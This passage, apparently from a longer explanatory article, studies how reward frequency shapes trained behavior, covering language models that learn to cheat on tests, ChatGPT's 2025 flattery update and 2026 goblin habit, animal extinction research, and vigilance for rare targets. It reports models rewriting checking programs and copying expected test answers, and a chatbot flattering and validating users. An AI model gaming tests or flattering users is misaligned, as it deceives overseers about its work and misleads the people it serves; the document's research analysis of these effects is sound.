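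The researchers trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, with cheating in 5, 10 or 20 percent of them, to test whether a larger share would worsen the cheating. All three models began cheating earlier when the share was larger. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate ended near 80 percent whatever the share. In Qwen2.5-3B, it leveled off at about 19 percent with the smallest share and at roughly 45 to 52 percent with the larger ones.

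Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating examples is what matters. But every set had 2,000 examples, so the number of cheating examples rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, and this test can't separate the two. The difference matters to a developer with a much larger data set, because adding honest examples would reduce the problem only if it depends on the share. If it depends on the number, the developer would have to find and remove the cheating examples.

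The habit also spread to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where some solutions passed the visible tests by cheating, for example by copying expected answers into the code. Among the solutions that passed these tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4 to 41 percent for a version specialized in programming. An automatic judge decided which solutions cheated, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with people. But the models had learned to rewrite the checking program in the puzzle and copied test answers on HumanEval, so they had picked up something more general than a single trick.

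## Two ChatGPT incidents: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

OpenAI has twice released a version of ChatGPT with an unwanted habit that the company later traced to rewards. In 2025 the chatbot flattered its users, and a few months later newer versions began using goblins in their metaphors. OpenAI explained both incidents publicly but never published how often its models earned those rewards.

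### The flattery update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised everything. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

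By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

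This explanation is the company's own assessment. OpenAI published no reward weights, no figures for how often each reward gave a signal, and no ablation (a repeat of the training with one of the changes left out). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much of the signal was new. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but this account has no numbers either.

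### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new model liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back to it daily.

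That result was weak evidence that the update was sound. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the new reward was based on the same kind of clicks. A model that had learned to get approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test.

After talking with the model, some expert testers warned that it felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favorable.

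The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also flattering, and the reward added in April can't explain that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

### How a new reward can cancel an old restraint

By the covariance law, flattery becomes more common if flattering answers tend to have a higher combined score. A new reward that favors flattery can therefore outweigh the primary reward, even if the primary reward favors frank answers as much as before. This may be what OpenAI meant by saying that the primary signal lost influence.

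*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training with a KL penalty increases sycophancy. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the model close to its starting point, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief get a higher average reward than answers that correct it. When the penalty is weak, sycophancy can rise even if agreeing answers have the lower average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.5, while 95 percent of agreeing answers get 0.4 and the other 5 percent get 1, for an average of 0.43. With a penalty strength of β = 1, agreeing answers become slightly less common. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise nearly eightfold because training puts much more weight on the few answers with a reward of 1.

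The condition holds for flattery only if user feedback favors it, and the evidence for that is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three data sets in which people compared pairs of answers. The closest to ChatGPT's thumbs data is probably Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 20 percent, with the rest tied. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew from 9 to 23 percentage points. In a data set that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often on such claims.

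Other parts of the update could also have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with no further training. ChatGPT's memory feature supplies similar information. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

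Another possible source of the flattery is the training on example answers that models receive before reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces three families of open models through their training and finds that this stage generally caused the largest single rise in social sycophancy, such as excessive validation. On a separate measure using mathematics and medical questions, models were less sycophantic after this stage than before it.

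### Meta's test of a similar reward

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on a third reward, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

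| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn while the user was still writing.

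Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, but Han and colleagues used a million past messages to train a reward model that could score every answer to the prompts assigned to it. A signal that users rarely give can thus become a reward on every answer. OpenAI has not said whether it turned its thumbs data into a reward in the same way.

The experiment supports the idea that a modest weight on user approval can change a model's manner and make it less helpful. It didn't measure sycophancy, so it doesn't reproduce the ChatGPT incident. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so the heart and helpfulness rewards didn't compete over the same answers during training.

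### Goblins from the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the creatures came up much more often with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, explains what a second investigation found.

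One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy," had a system prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. On average, goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

The prompt's request for playful language could explain part of this difference. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin." The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets OpenAI audited. Shapira and colleagues' condition calls for this kind of comparison, but OpenAI did not say how large the score differences were.

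The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions rose tenfold with the prompt, from 0.1 to 1 percent of answers, they might also rise about tenfold without it, from 0.001 to 0.01 percent. This would happen if training had raised one number in the network that affects the word in every setting, because adding a constant to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its probability by about the same factor everywhere.

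OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other settings, much as a motive learned on one task may carry over to others. The other rewards probably did little to stop it, because an occasional mention of a goblin does not make a correct answer wrong, so the model would lose almost no reward for it outside the Nerdy setting.

### The loop through reused answers

The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's answers as examples for further training. If some highly rewarded answers mention goblins, the next round of training directly teaches the model to mention them, and it then produces more such answers for the following round.

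Whether such a loop grows depends on how much of the data comes from models. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the rate of goblins by g, and a share s of the next model's examples comes from the current one. The rest has an ordinary rate x₀. If the current model starts at rate x, the next one starts at

s · g · x + (1 − s) · x₀.

With g = 1.5 and half the examples reused, the starting rate levels off at twice the ordinary rate. With 80 percent reused, s · g is 1.2, and the rate keeps growing by at least 20 percent per round while the word is still rare.

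In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The example answers used to train it contained many mentions of both, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits too. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant," as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

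Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a goblin habit spreads in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using example answers instead of rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to mention goblins under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The habit mostly stayed under that prompt, where the model mentioned goblins at a rate 62 percentage points higher than under others. When they trained the habit under "You are a helpful assistant" instead, the model mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others. An unusual prompt can therefore limit where a habit appears. This makes the reused answers a more likely explanation for how OpenAI's goblins spread, though reinforcement learning may spread habits differently.

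Another of their tests resembles the loop. When the model's only goblin training was under particular system prompts, it mentioned goblins in 0.4 percent of answers under other prompts. When it had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised that rate from 46 to 68 percent. If a model already mentions goblins by default, further training under a special prompt may make it mention them more under other prompts too.

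Zhao and colleagues also largely stopped the spread. They repeated the training under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt. Mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while the habit remained just as strong under the training prompt. This fits the explanation that OpenAI's goblins spread because nothing discouraged them in other settings.

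### Did the most frequent reward win?

In the flattery incident, OpenAI describes a change in the combined score, which depends on the direction and size of each reward as well as its frequency. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which reward was more frequent, so the incident doesn't show that a more frequent reward displaced a rarer one. The thumbs reward may have applied to fewer answers than the primary reward and still made flattering answers score higher overall, if the primary reward favored other answers only slightly.

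The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses to users, but OpenAI has not published its share of training. That share could have been much larger, since a developer may train a new personality far more often than customers choose it. If it was also small, the incident would count against the claim that the most frequent reward dominates, because a reward for a rare setting changed behavior everywhere. Even then, the goblin habit, unlike flattery, did not have to outweigh another objective, since a frequent reward for correct answers does little to prevent a habit that doesn't make answers wrong.

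OpenAI could have learned more about the flattery update by training the model with each of the eight combinations of including or leaving out the new feedback, memory and data. It could also have varied only the weight on the thumbs reward, as Meta did with hearts. Before training, and with less compute, it could have sampled answers to users with mistaken beliefs, compared how each reward scored agreement and correction, and counted the rollout groups in which those scores differed.

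To explain the goblins, we still need to know what share of training prompts used the Nerdy personality. OpenAI could then separate the effects of the Nerdy reward and the reused answers by training a goblin-free starting model four times, with both, with each alone, and with neither. If goblins still appeared outside the Nerdy setting in the run with only the reward, reinforcement learning alone would have been enough to spread them.

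## When the reward stops: persistence, relapse and forgotten dangers

When OpenAI withdrew the reward that had favored goblins, it also filtered creature words out of its training data. Withdrawing a reward does not by itself undo the behavior learned from it. In the policy-gradient methods used on language models, the withdrawal has no direct effect, because every advantage is then zero and the policy stays the same until training on something else changes it.

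When a lever stops delivering food, a rat presses it less and less, a decline psychologists call extinction. Its speed depends on how often pressing the lever used to produce food, but experiments seem to contradict each other about whether the habit lasts longer after rare rewards or frequent ones.

### Habits that outlast their rewards

Behavior that earned a reward only some of the time usually lasts longer after rewards stop than behavior that earned one every time. Psychologists have studied this partial reinforcement extinction effect since the 1930s. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports on children who had to learn a rule about the order of their responses. One group got a reward for every correct response and the other for only some of them, until the rewards stopped for both groups.

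| Correct responses | During training | After rewards stopped | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded every time | 74.9% | 51.3% | 23.5 |
| Rewarded sometimes | 65.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 |

The children on the partial schedule learned less well but kept more of what they had learned. The two groups' simple averages across the two phases were therefore within a point of each other.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. Twenty empty presses mean twenty missing rewards if every press used to bring food, but only two if one press in ten did. The animal on the leaner schedule also has more trouble telling that anything has changed. When each press has a one-in-ten chance of reward, 22 presses in a row will all be empty about 10 percent of the time, even while the schedule is still running.

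An experiment by Dyal and Sytsma supports the idea that animals persist longer when their training more closely resembles extinction. The course text *Resistance to Extinction* describes how two groups of animals had one session of partial reward and one of continuous reward, in opposite orders. The group that had the partial session last persisted longer, although both groups had the same amount of partial reward. *Avian Emotions* suggests that, when trials follow closely on one another, a partially rewarded animal learns to respond while it still remembers a failure, so another failure disrupts it less.

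The effect is common but not universal. Toads show the reverse, according to *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, and the reverse can also occur in other animals after very little training.

The simplest learning programs, like the toads, stop sooner if only some of their presses were rewarded. Suppose a program estimates what a press is worth, moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, and stops pressing when the estimate falls below 0.1. If every press used to earn 1, it stops after 22 empty presses. If only half did, its estimate starts at 0.5 and it stops after 16. To behave like a rat, the program needs some record of its past rewards. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a reinforcement-learning agent that showed the partial reinforcement effect, using the time since its last reward to infer which situation it was in.

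### Behavioral momentum

The opposite result comes mainly from experiments in which an animal alternates between two or more situations, each marked by its own signal. John Nevin developed the theory of behavioral momentum from these experiments. *The Momentum of Compliance* (Nevin, 1996) describes one that he published with Tota, Torquato and Shull in 1990. Three hungry pigeons could peck a left and a right key, and the color of both keys showed which schedule was running.

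| Key color | Food per hour, right key | Food per hour, left key | Right-key pecking before disruption | Resistance to disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 15 | 45 | lowest | high |
| Red | 15 | 0 | slightly below white | low |
| White | 60 | 0 | highest | high |

The researchers then disrupted the pecking by feeding the birds beforehand, letting them eat their fill in one long session, or stopping the food. Persistence depended less on the pecking rate on the right key than on the total food that came with each color. Under green light, food from the left key reduced pecking on the right key, as the matching law predicts. But when all food stopped, right-key pecking fell more slowly under green than under red, and the red rate dropped below the green rate. All three birds showed this pattern in all three tests.

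*Resistance to Change from Bench to Bedside (and Back Again)* (Craig, Ringdahl and Sullivan, 2024) also describes a companion experiment in which free food made pecking more persistent in the situation where it arrived. Two adults with developmental disabilities behaved similarly when they sorted colored utensils for coffee or popcorn. A music channel on television distracted them less from sorting the color that came with more frequent rewards, whether they earned the extra rewards or got them free.

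The theory uses an analogy from physics in which a response's rate is like an object's velocity and its resistance to disruption is like the object's mass. Rewards for a particular response set its rate, but its resistance to disruption comes from a learned association between the situation and all the rewards received there, whether or not that response earned them.

There is no reason to expect this second part from a policy-gradient program. A free reward cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average reward. A reward for the left key would lower the program's response rate on the right key, but it would not make the remaining right-key responses persist longer once their reward stopped.

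### Can one equation hold both results?

Nevin and Timothy Shahan combined the two tendencies in an equation that appears in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*. If B₀ is the rate of a behavior before extinction and Bₜ is its rate after t sessions, then

Bₜ / B₀ = 10^( −t(c + d·r + p·Rₐ) / √(r + Rₐ) ).

Here r is the number of rewards per hour the behavior used to earn, and Rₐ is the hourly number for an alternative behavior. The constant c represents the effect of breaking the link between response and reward, d represents the disruption from the sudden absence of rewards, and p represents the suppression caused by rewarding the alternative.

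Without an alternative, the size of the exponent is t(c + d·r)/√r. The old reward rate r slows extinction through the denominator, which is the momentum effect, but speeds it up through the numerator, because an animal notices the loss of frequent rewards more easily. The behavior lasts longest when r = c/d.

With the illustrative values c = 1 and d = 0.001, behavior is most persistent when it has earned 1,000 rewards an hour. Below that rate, more frequent rewards make behavior more persistent. After three sessions without food, a behavior that had earned 60 rewards an hour would occur at 39 percent of its original rate, and one that had earned 15 would occur at 16 percent. Above 1,000 an hour, more frequent rewards make behavior less persistent, so the equation can produce a partial reinforcement effect when one of the schedules is very rich.

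A 1998 experiment by Cohen shows a problem with this solution. Rats pressed a lever for about 120 or 30 rewards an hour. Once rewards stopped, pressing lasted longer under the richer schedule if the two had alternated within sessions or from one session to the next, but longer under the leaner one if each had run alone for a long period before its own extinction test. The equation predicts equal persistence at these rates when c/d is √(30 × 120), or 60. To fit the results, c/d must be above 60 when the schedules alternate often and below 60 when they do not, and the theory doesn't explain the change. Craig and colleagues object that such fits need large, unexplained differences in the constants.

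The theory also implies that how fast an animal responds should not affect how long it persists. But when Nevin and others matched the food from a ratio and an interval schedule in 2001, the pigeons pecked more slowly on the interval schedule and persisted longer on it. Craig and colleagues conclude that the theory is wrong but useful for choosing what to test. The critiques they cite include one that Nevin co-wrote in 2017.

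Reward size predicts persistence even less reliably than reward rate does. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* reviews experiments in which larger rewards clearly increased persistence, increased it only in certain contexts, or did not increase it at all.

Both findings can be right, because they describe different experiments. An animal that has known only one schedule seems to respond to how noticeable the change is when reward stops, while an animal that moves between schedules persists longer in the richer one. But no known mechanism explains both results, so neither gives a general rule about how reward frequency affects persistence.

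### When the replacement stops paying

Therapists often treat a harmful habit by rewarding a better behavior in its place. A child who hits others to escape schoolwork might learn to ask for a break. If adults later stop granting the breaks, the hitting may return. Psychologists call this resurgence. Nevin and colleagues (2016) distinguish it from reinstatement, in which an old behavior returns because its own reward reappears.

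In Nevin and Shahan's equation, rewards for asking have a temporary and a lasting effect. While the rewards continue, the term p·Rₐ suppresses the hitting. When they stop, that term disappears from the numerator, but the rewards already received still add mass in the denominator. The next table uses the same constants as before, with p = 0.05 and hitting that used to earn 60 rewards an hour.

| Rewards per hour for asking | Sessions of treatment | Hitting at the end of treatment | Hitting one session after rewards stop |
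|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | 0.2% of old rate | 34% |
| 30 | 5 | 4.5% | 21% |
| 120 | 20 | practically none | 2% |

Generous rewards make the treatment look better while it lasts but make relapse worse afterward. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, examined 24 data sets on remedies based on this reasoning: fewer rewards for the problem behavior before treatment, fewer for its replacement, a longer treatment, and all three combined. The prediction that longer treatment reduces relapse is doubtful, since Craig and colleagues point to a growing number of laboratory studies in which the length of treatment had little or no effect.

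Where the replacement is learned may matter too. Mace and colleagues (2010) studied two patients whose problem behavior earned 48 rewards an hour. Once all rewards stopped, the problem behavior lasted longest in a setting where appropriate requests had earned up to 180 more an hour. It faded sooner when the patients had learned to make requests in a separate setting, even after the therapists combined features of that setting with features of the one where the problem behavior had earned rewards. Podlesnik and Shahan (2010), in *Extinction, Relapse, and Behavioral Momentum*, link several kinds of relapse to the earlier rate of reward in a situation.

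Something like resurgence could occur in a language model without any added mass. If training mainly raises the softmax score of a new answer, the old answer becomes rare but keeps its score. Later training that lowers the new answer's score would then return most of the lost probability to the old one. Less would return if the original training had also lowered the old answer's score.

### Dangers avoided and dangers forgotten

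Avoiding a danger is a special case, because success removes the experience that taught the behavior. In experiments by Richard Solomon and his colleagues, dogs learned to jump a barrier at a signal that a shock was coming, and they could go on jumping for many trials without another shock. A dog that jumps every time never finds out whether the shock would still come, so its experience never contradicts what it learned.

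A program that stores a separate value for each situation and action would behave like the dogs. It updates only the values of actions it tries, so the low value of a fatal action it avoids doesn't change. A neural network doesn't store these values separately, so training it on one situation can change its predictions for others. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that such networks can forget a danger because they have learned to avoid it.

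They studied the deep Q-network, or DQN, an early method in which a network predicts the total future reward of each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The network trains on random samples from a store of recent experiences. While the agent is still failing, the store contains many catastrophes. As the agent improves, new and safe experiences replace them, until no training examples of the dangerous situations remain. The network's predictions for those situations can then drift upward, and the agent returns to them and fails again. A very large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the catastrophe.

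The simplest example is a player whose position on a hill runs from 0 to 1. Each step moves the player left or right by about 0.01, with some noise, and earns a reward equal to the position, so the reward increases with height. Beyond either end the player falls and the episode ends. The easy solution is to climb to a safe height and turn back before the edge. The DQN learned this quickly, but with more training it came to move right wherever it was and fell off again. On Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it settled into a constant rate of failures.

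The proposed remedy was a second network, trained to predict the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Lipton and colleagues kept the states just before each catastrophe in a permanent store and drew half of the second network's training examples from it. They then subtracted the predicted danger from the target that the DQN learns to match:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′).

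Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, Q is the predicted future reward of the best action a′ in that state, and λ sets the strength of the fear. The agent now receives a warning before it reaches the edge, even if it has not fallen for a long time.

On the hill, with λ = 40 and a warning range of five steps, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, five steps were too few because the agent could no longer save the pole by the time the warning came. Performance became much more reliable with a range of 20 steps. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the ordinary DQN more often on its catastrophes, but this did not help. The early warning seems to have mattered as well as the memory.

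The results on Atari games varied more. The researchers treated every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear signal raised the score and the agent lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it raised the score, but the agent died about as often as before. The largest improvement came in Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. The ordinary DQN never scored in this game, so it had no good policy to forget, and the improvement probably came from the more frequent feedback.

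Fear can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, a fear signal of strength λ lowers the average reward by at most λε. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 at the strength of 0.5 used for Atari, but could be as large as 0.4 at the strength of 40 used on the hill. At that higher strength, the guarantee is weak unless danger states are extremely rare.

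Forgetting also occurs outside DQNs. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent trained on Pong with a policy-gradient method while an overseer blocked every catastrophic action. The agent kept attempting such actions about once in a hundred episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not reduce the attempts, but setting the learning rate to zero did. The attempts therefore seem to have persisted because the agent was still learning.

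A language model that always refuses dangerous requests is in a similar position, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is a refusal. But unlike the edge of the hill, dangerous requests keep appearing, so a developer can at least see when the model starts failing to refuse them.

### What language models keep after further training

Researchers studying language models have mostly asked how the method of later training affects earlier abilities, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce fixed example answers. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate from images using compass directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. The model scored 80.8 percent on the test before training, 91.8 percent after reinforcement learning and 1.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning, according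 to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the cause by comparing four methods that differ in two respects.

| | Model learns from its own answers | Model learns from fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only raises good answers | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Also lowers bad answers | GRPO | SimPO |

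The two methods in the middle column reached the same performance on the new task while moving the model less from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Lowering the probability of bad answers made no noticeable difference. KL divergence on the new task closely predicted how much the model forgot old tasks (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without testing the old skills.

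A model that learns from its own answers can only strengthen what it already sometimes writes, so it tends to solve a new task in a way close to its existing behavior. Fixed examples may pull it toward wording it would almost never have produced. The advantage of reinforcement learning is still somewhat surprising, because it tends to concentrate on a few good answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to cover all its examples. Lambert's explanation is that a language model has many separate clusters of likely answers, so reinforcement learning can shift the cluster for the new task and leave the others mostly alone.

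Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that GRPO caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a GRPO run caused less forgetting too, which again suggests that the source of the answers matters. But the KL divergence was a much weaker predictor here. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27), and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. They estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the relationship.

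Some developers no longer use a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models trained without one. His own team dropped it from a recipe for coding agents because it lowered the reward, although it had also made collapses less severe. The training of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 still limits another kind of drift by skipping tokens whose probability differs too much between the model in training and the version that wrote the answer.

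Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues varied the training method, but not how often the earlier behavior had been rewarded. The animal results on frequency and persistence are therefore only a hypothesis for language models. The usual explanations for those results don't transfer easily, because a rat can notice that the food has stopped, while a language model ordinarily doesn't receive its reward as input.

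Frequent rewards might still protect a behavior by pushing its probability closer to one. Suppose two models refuse dangerous requests 99 and 99.99 percent of the time, and later training lowers the log-odds of refusing by 5 in both. The first model would then refuse 40 percent of the time and the second 98.5 percent. Before the later training, a test on a hundred prompts would hardly have distinguished the two models.

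To test the effect of frequency itself, a developer could train two copies of a model to the same measured log-odds of refusal, rewarding every refusal in one copy and a random fifth of them in the other. The developer would then give both copies the same further training with no safety reward. If the copies lost their refusals at different rates, the reward schedule would have had an effect that could not be seen in the refusal rate before the further training.

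## People watching for rare signals

Someone watching for a rare event is seldom rewarded for looking. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they had been on watch. MITRE's *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, reports that the decline was greatest when signals were brief, faint or improbable.

In 1958 the psychologist James Holland proposed that looking is a behavior like any other, and that finding a signal is its reward. He asked people to sit in the dark and report whenever the pointer on a dial moved. They could see the dial only by pressing a key that lit it briefly, so he could count each look, or observing response, much as Herrnstein counted pecks.

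The schedule of signals determined how often people pressed to look. When signals came at fixed intervals, people pressed little after detecting one and faster as the next came due. When a signal came after a fixed number of presses, they pressed fast and steadily. Animals working for food show similar patterns. Later researchers gave people three meters with different schedules. With some combinations, people watched each meter according to its schedule, but with others they watched all three in much the same way.

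On a six-hour watch, people kept up their performance at 40, 20 and 10 signals an hour but missed many more at 7 or 4. Performance at 10 an hour also depended on how likely people were to get a shock for missing a signal.

Holland's account doesn't depend on fatigue or boredom, so it can apply to a trained language model, whose weights stay the same however many prompts it answers. Suppose an agent can check its work before it answers. The check lengthens the answer, which lowers the length reward by 0.01, and in one task in 200 it prevents an error that would lower the reward by 1. On average the check adds 0.005 and takes away 0.01, so training will gradually remove it.

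### Rare targets in full view

A radar signal may vanish before the operator looks, but an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005, with a simulated baggage search, that people still miss rare targets in such images. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) give the results of that study in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*.

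| Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Experts also miss more signals when signals are rare. Wolfe's team slipped 100 mammogram cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a Boston hospital, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in that workload, but only 12 percent when they read the same cases in one sitting, according to WBUR (2011). The difference between the two figures matters more than the 30 percent itself, which Wolfe warned doesn't measure the radiologists' usual performance because the set included many difficult cases.

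People also miss a target more often when that kind of target is rare. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analyzed a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

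People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other objects (lower sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts.

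Searchers also shift their criterion toward reporting a target when targets are common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98 percent of bags contained a target, and searchers raised more false alarms.

Feedback after every trial increased the shift by almost another standard deviation. Feedback reveals each miss, but when targets are rare, nearly all of it confirms that "nothing there" was right. Reinforcement learning also scores every answer, so experiments with feedback are a better comparison for training than those without it.

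Some causes of the misses have no counterpart in a language model. When Mathias Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last response, many did so immediately. These people had seen the target but had already pressed the usual key out of habit.

### Adding targets that are not real

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, which was to interrupt the search with short bursts of frequent targets and give feedback during them. This remedy also increased false alarms.

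*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that such trials work just as well when scattered through the task. People looked for a letter T among L's in 250 ordinary displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and circled the T after each one. People then found more of the T's in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

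In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Without feedback, people still found more of the letter that appeared in most of the extra displays. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets work mainly by making that particular target seem more common. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the frequent letter, which supports this conclusion.

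Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the image of a real passenger's bag and afterward displays a message that the threat was artificial. Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance and decide who needs retraining. In June 2006, 501 of the 830 screeners at Orlando's airport failed such a test, according to AviationPros' *Orlando Airport Security Fails to Detect Dangerous Items* (2006).

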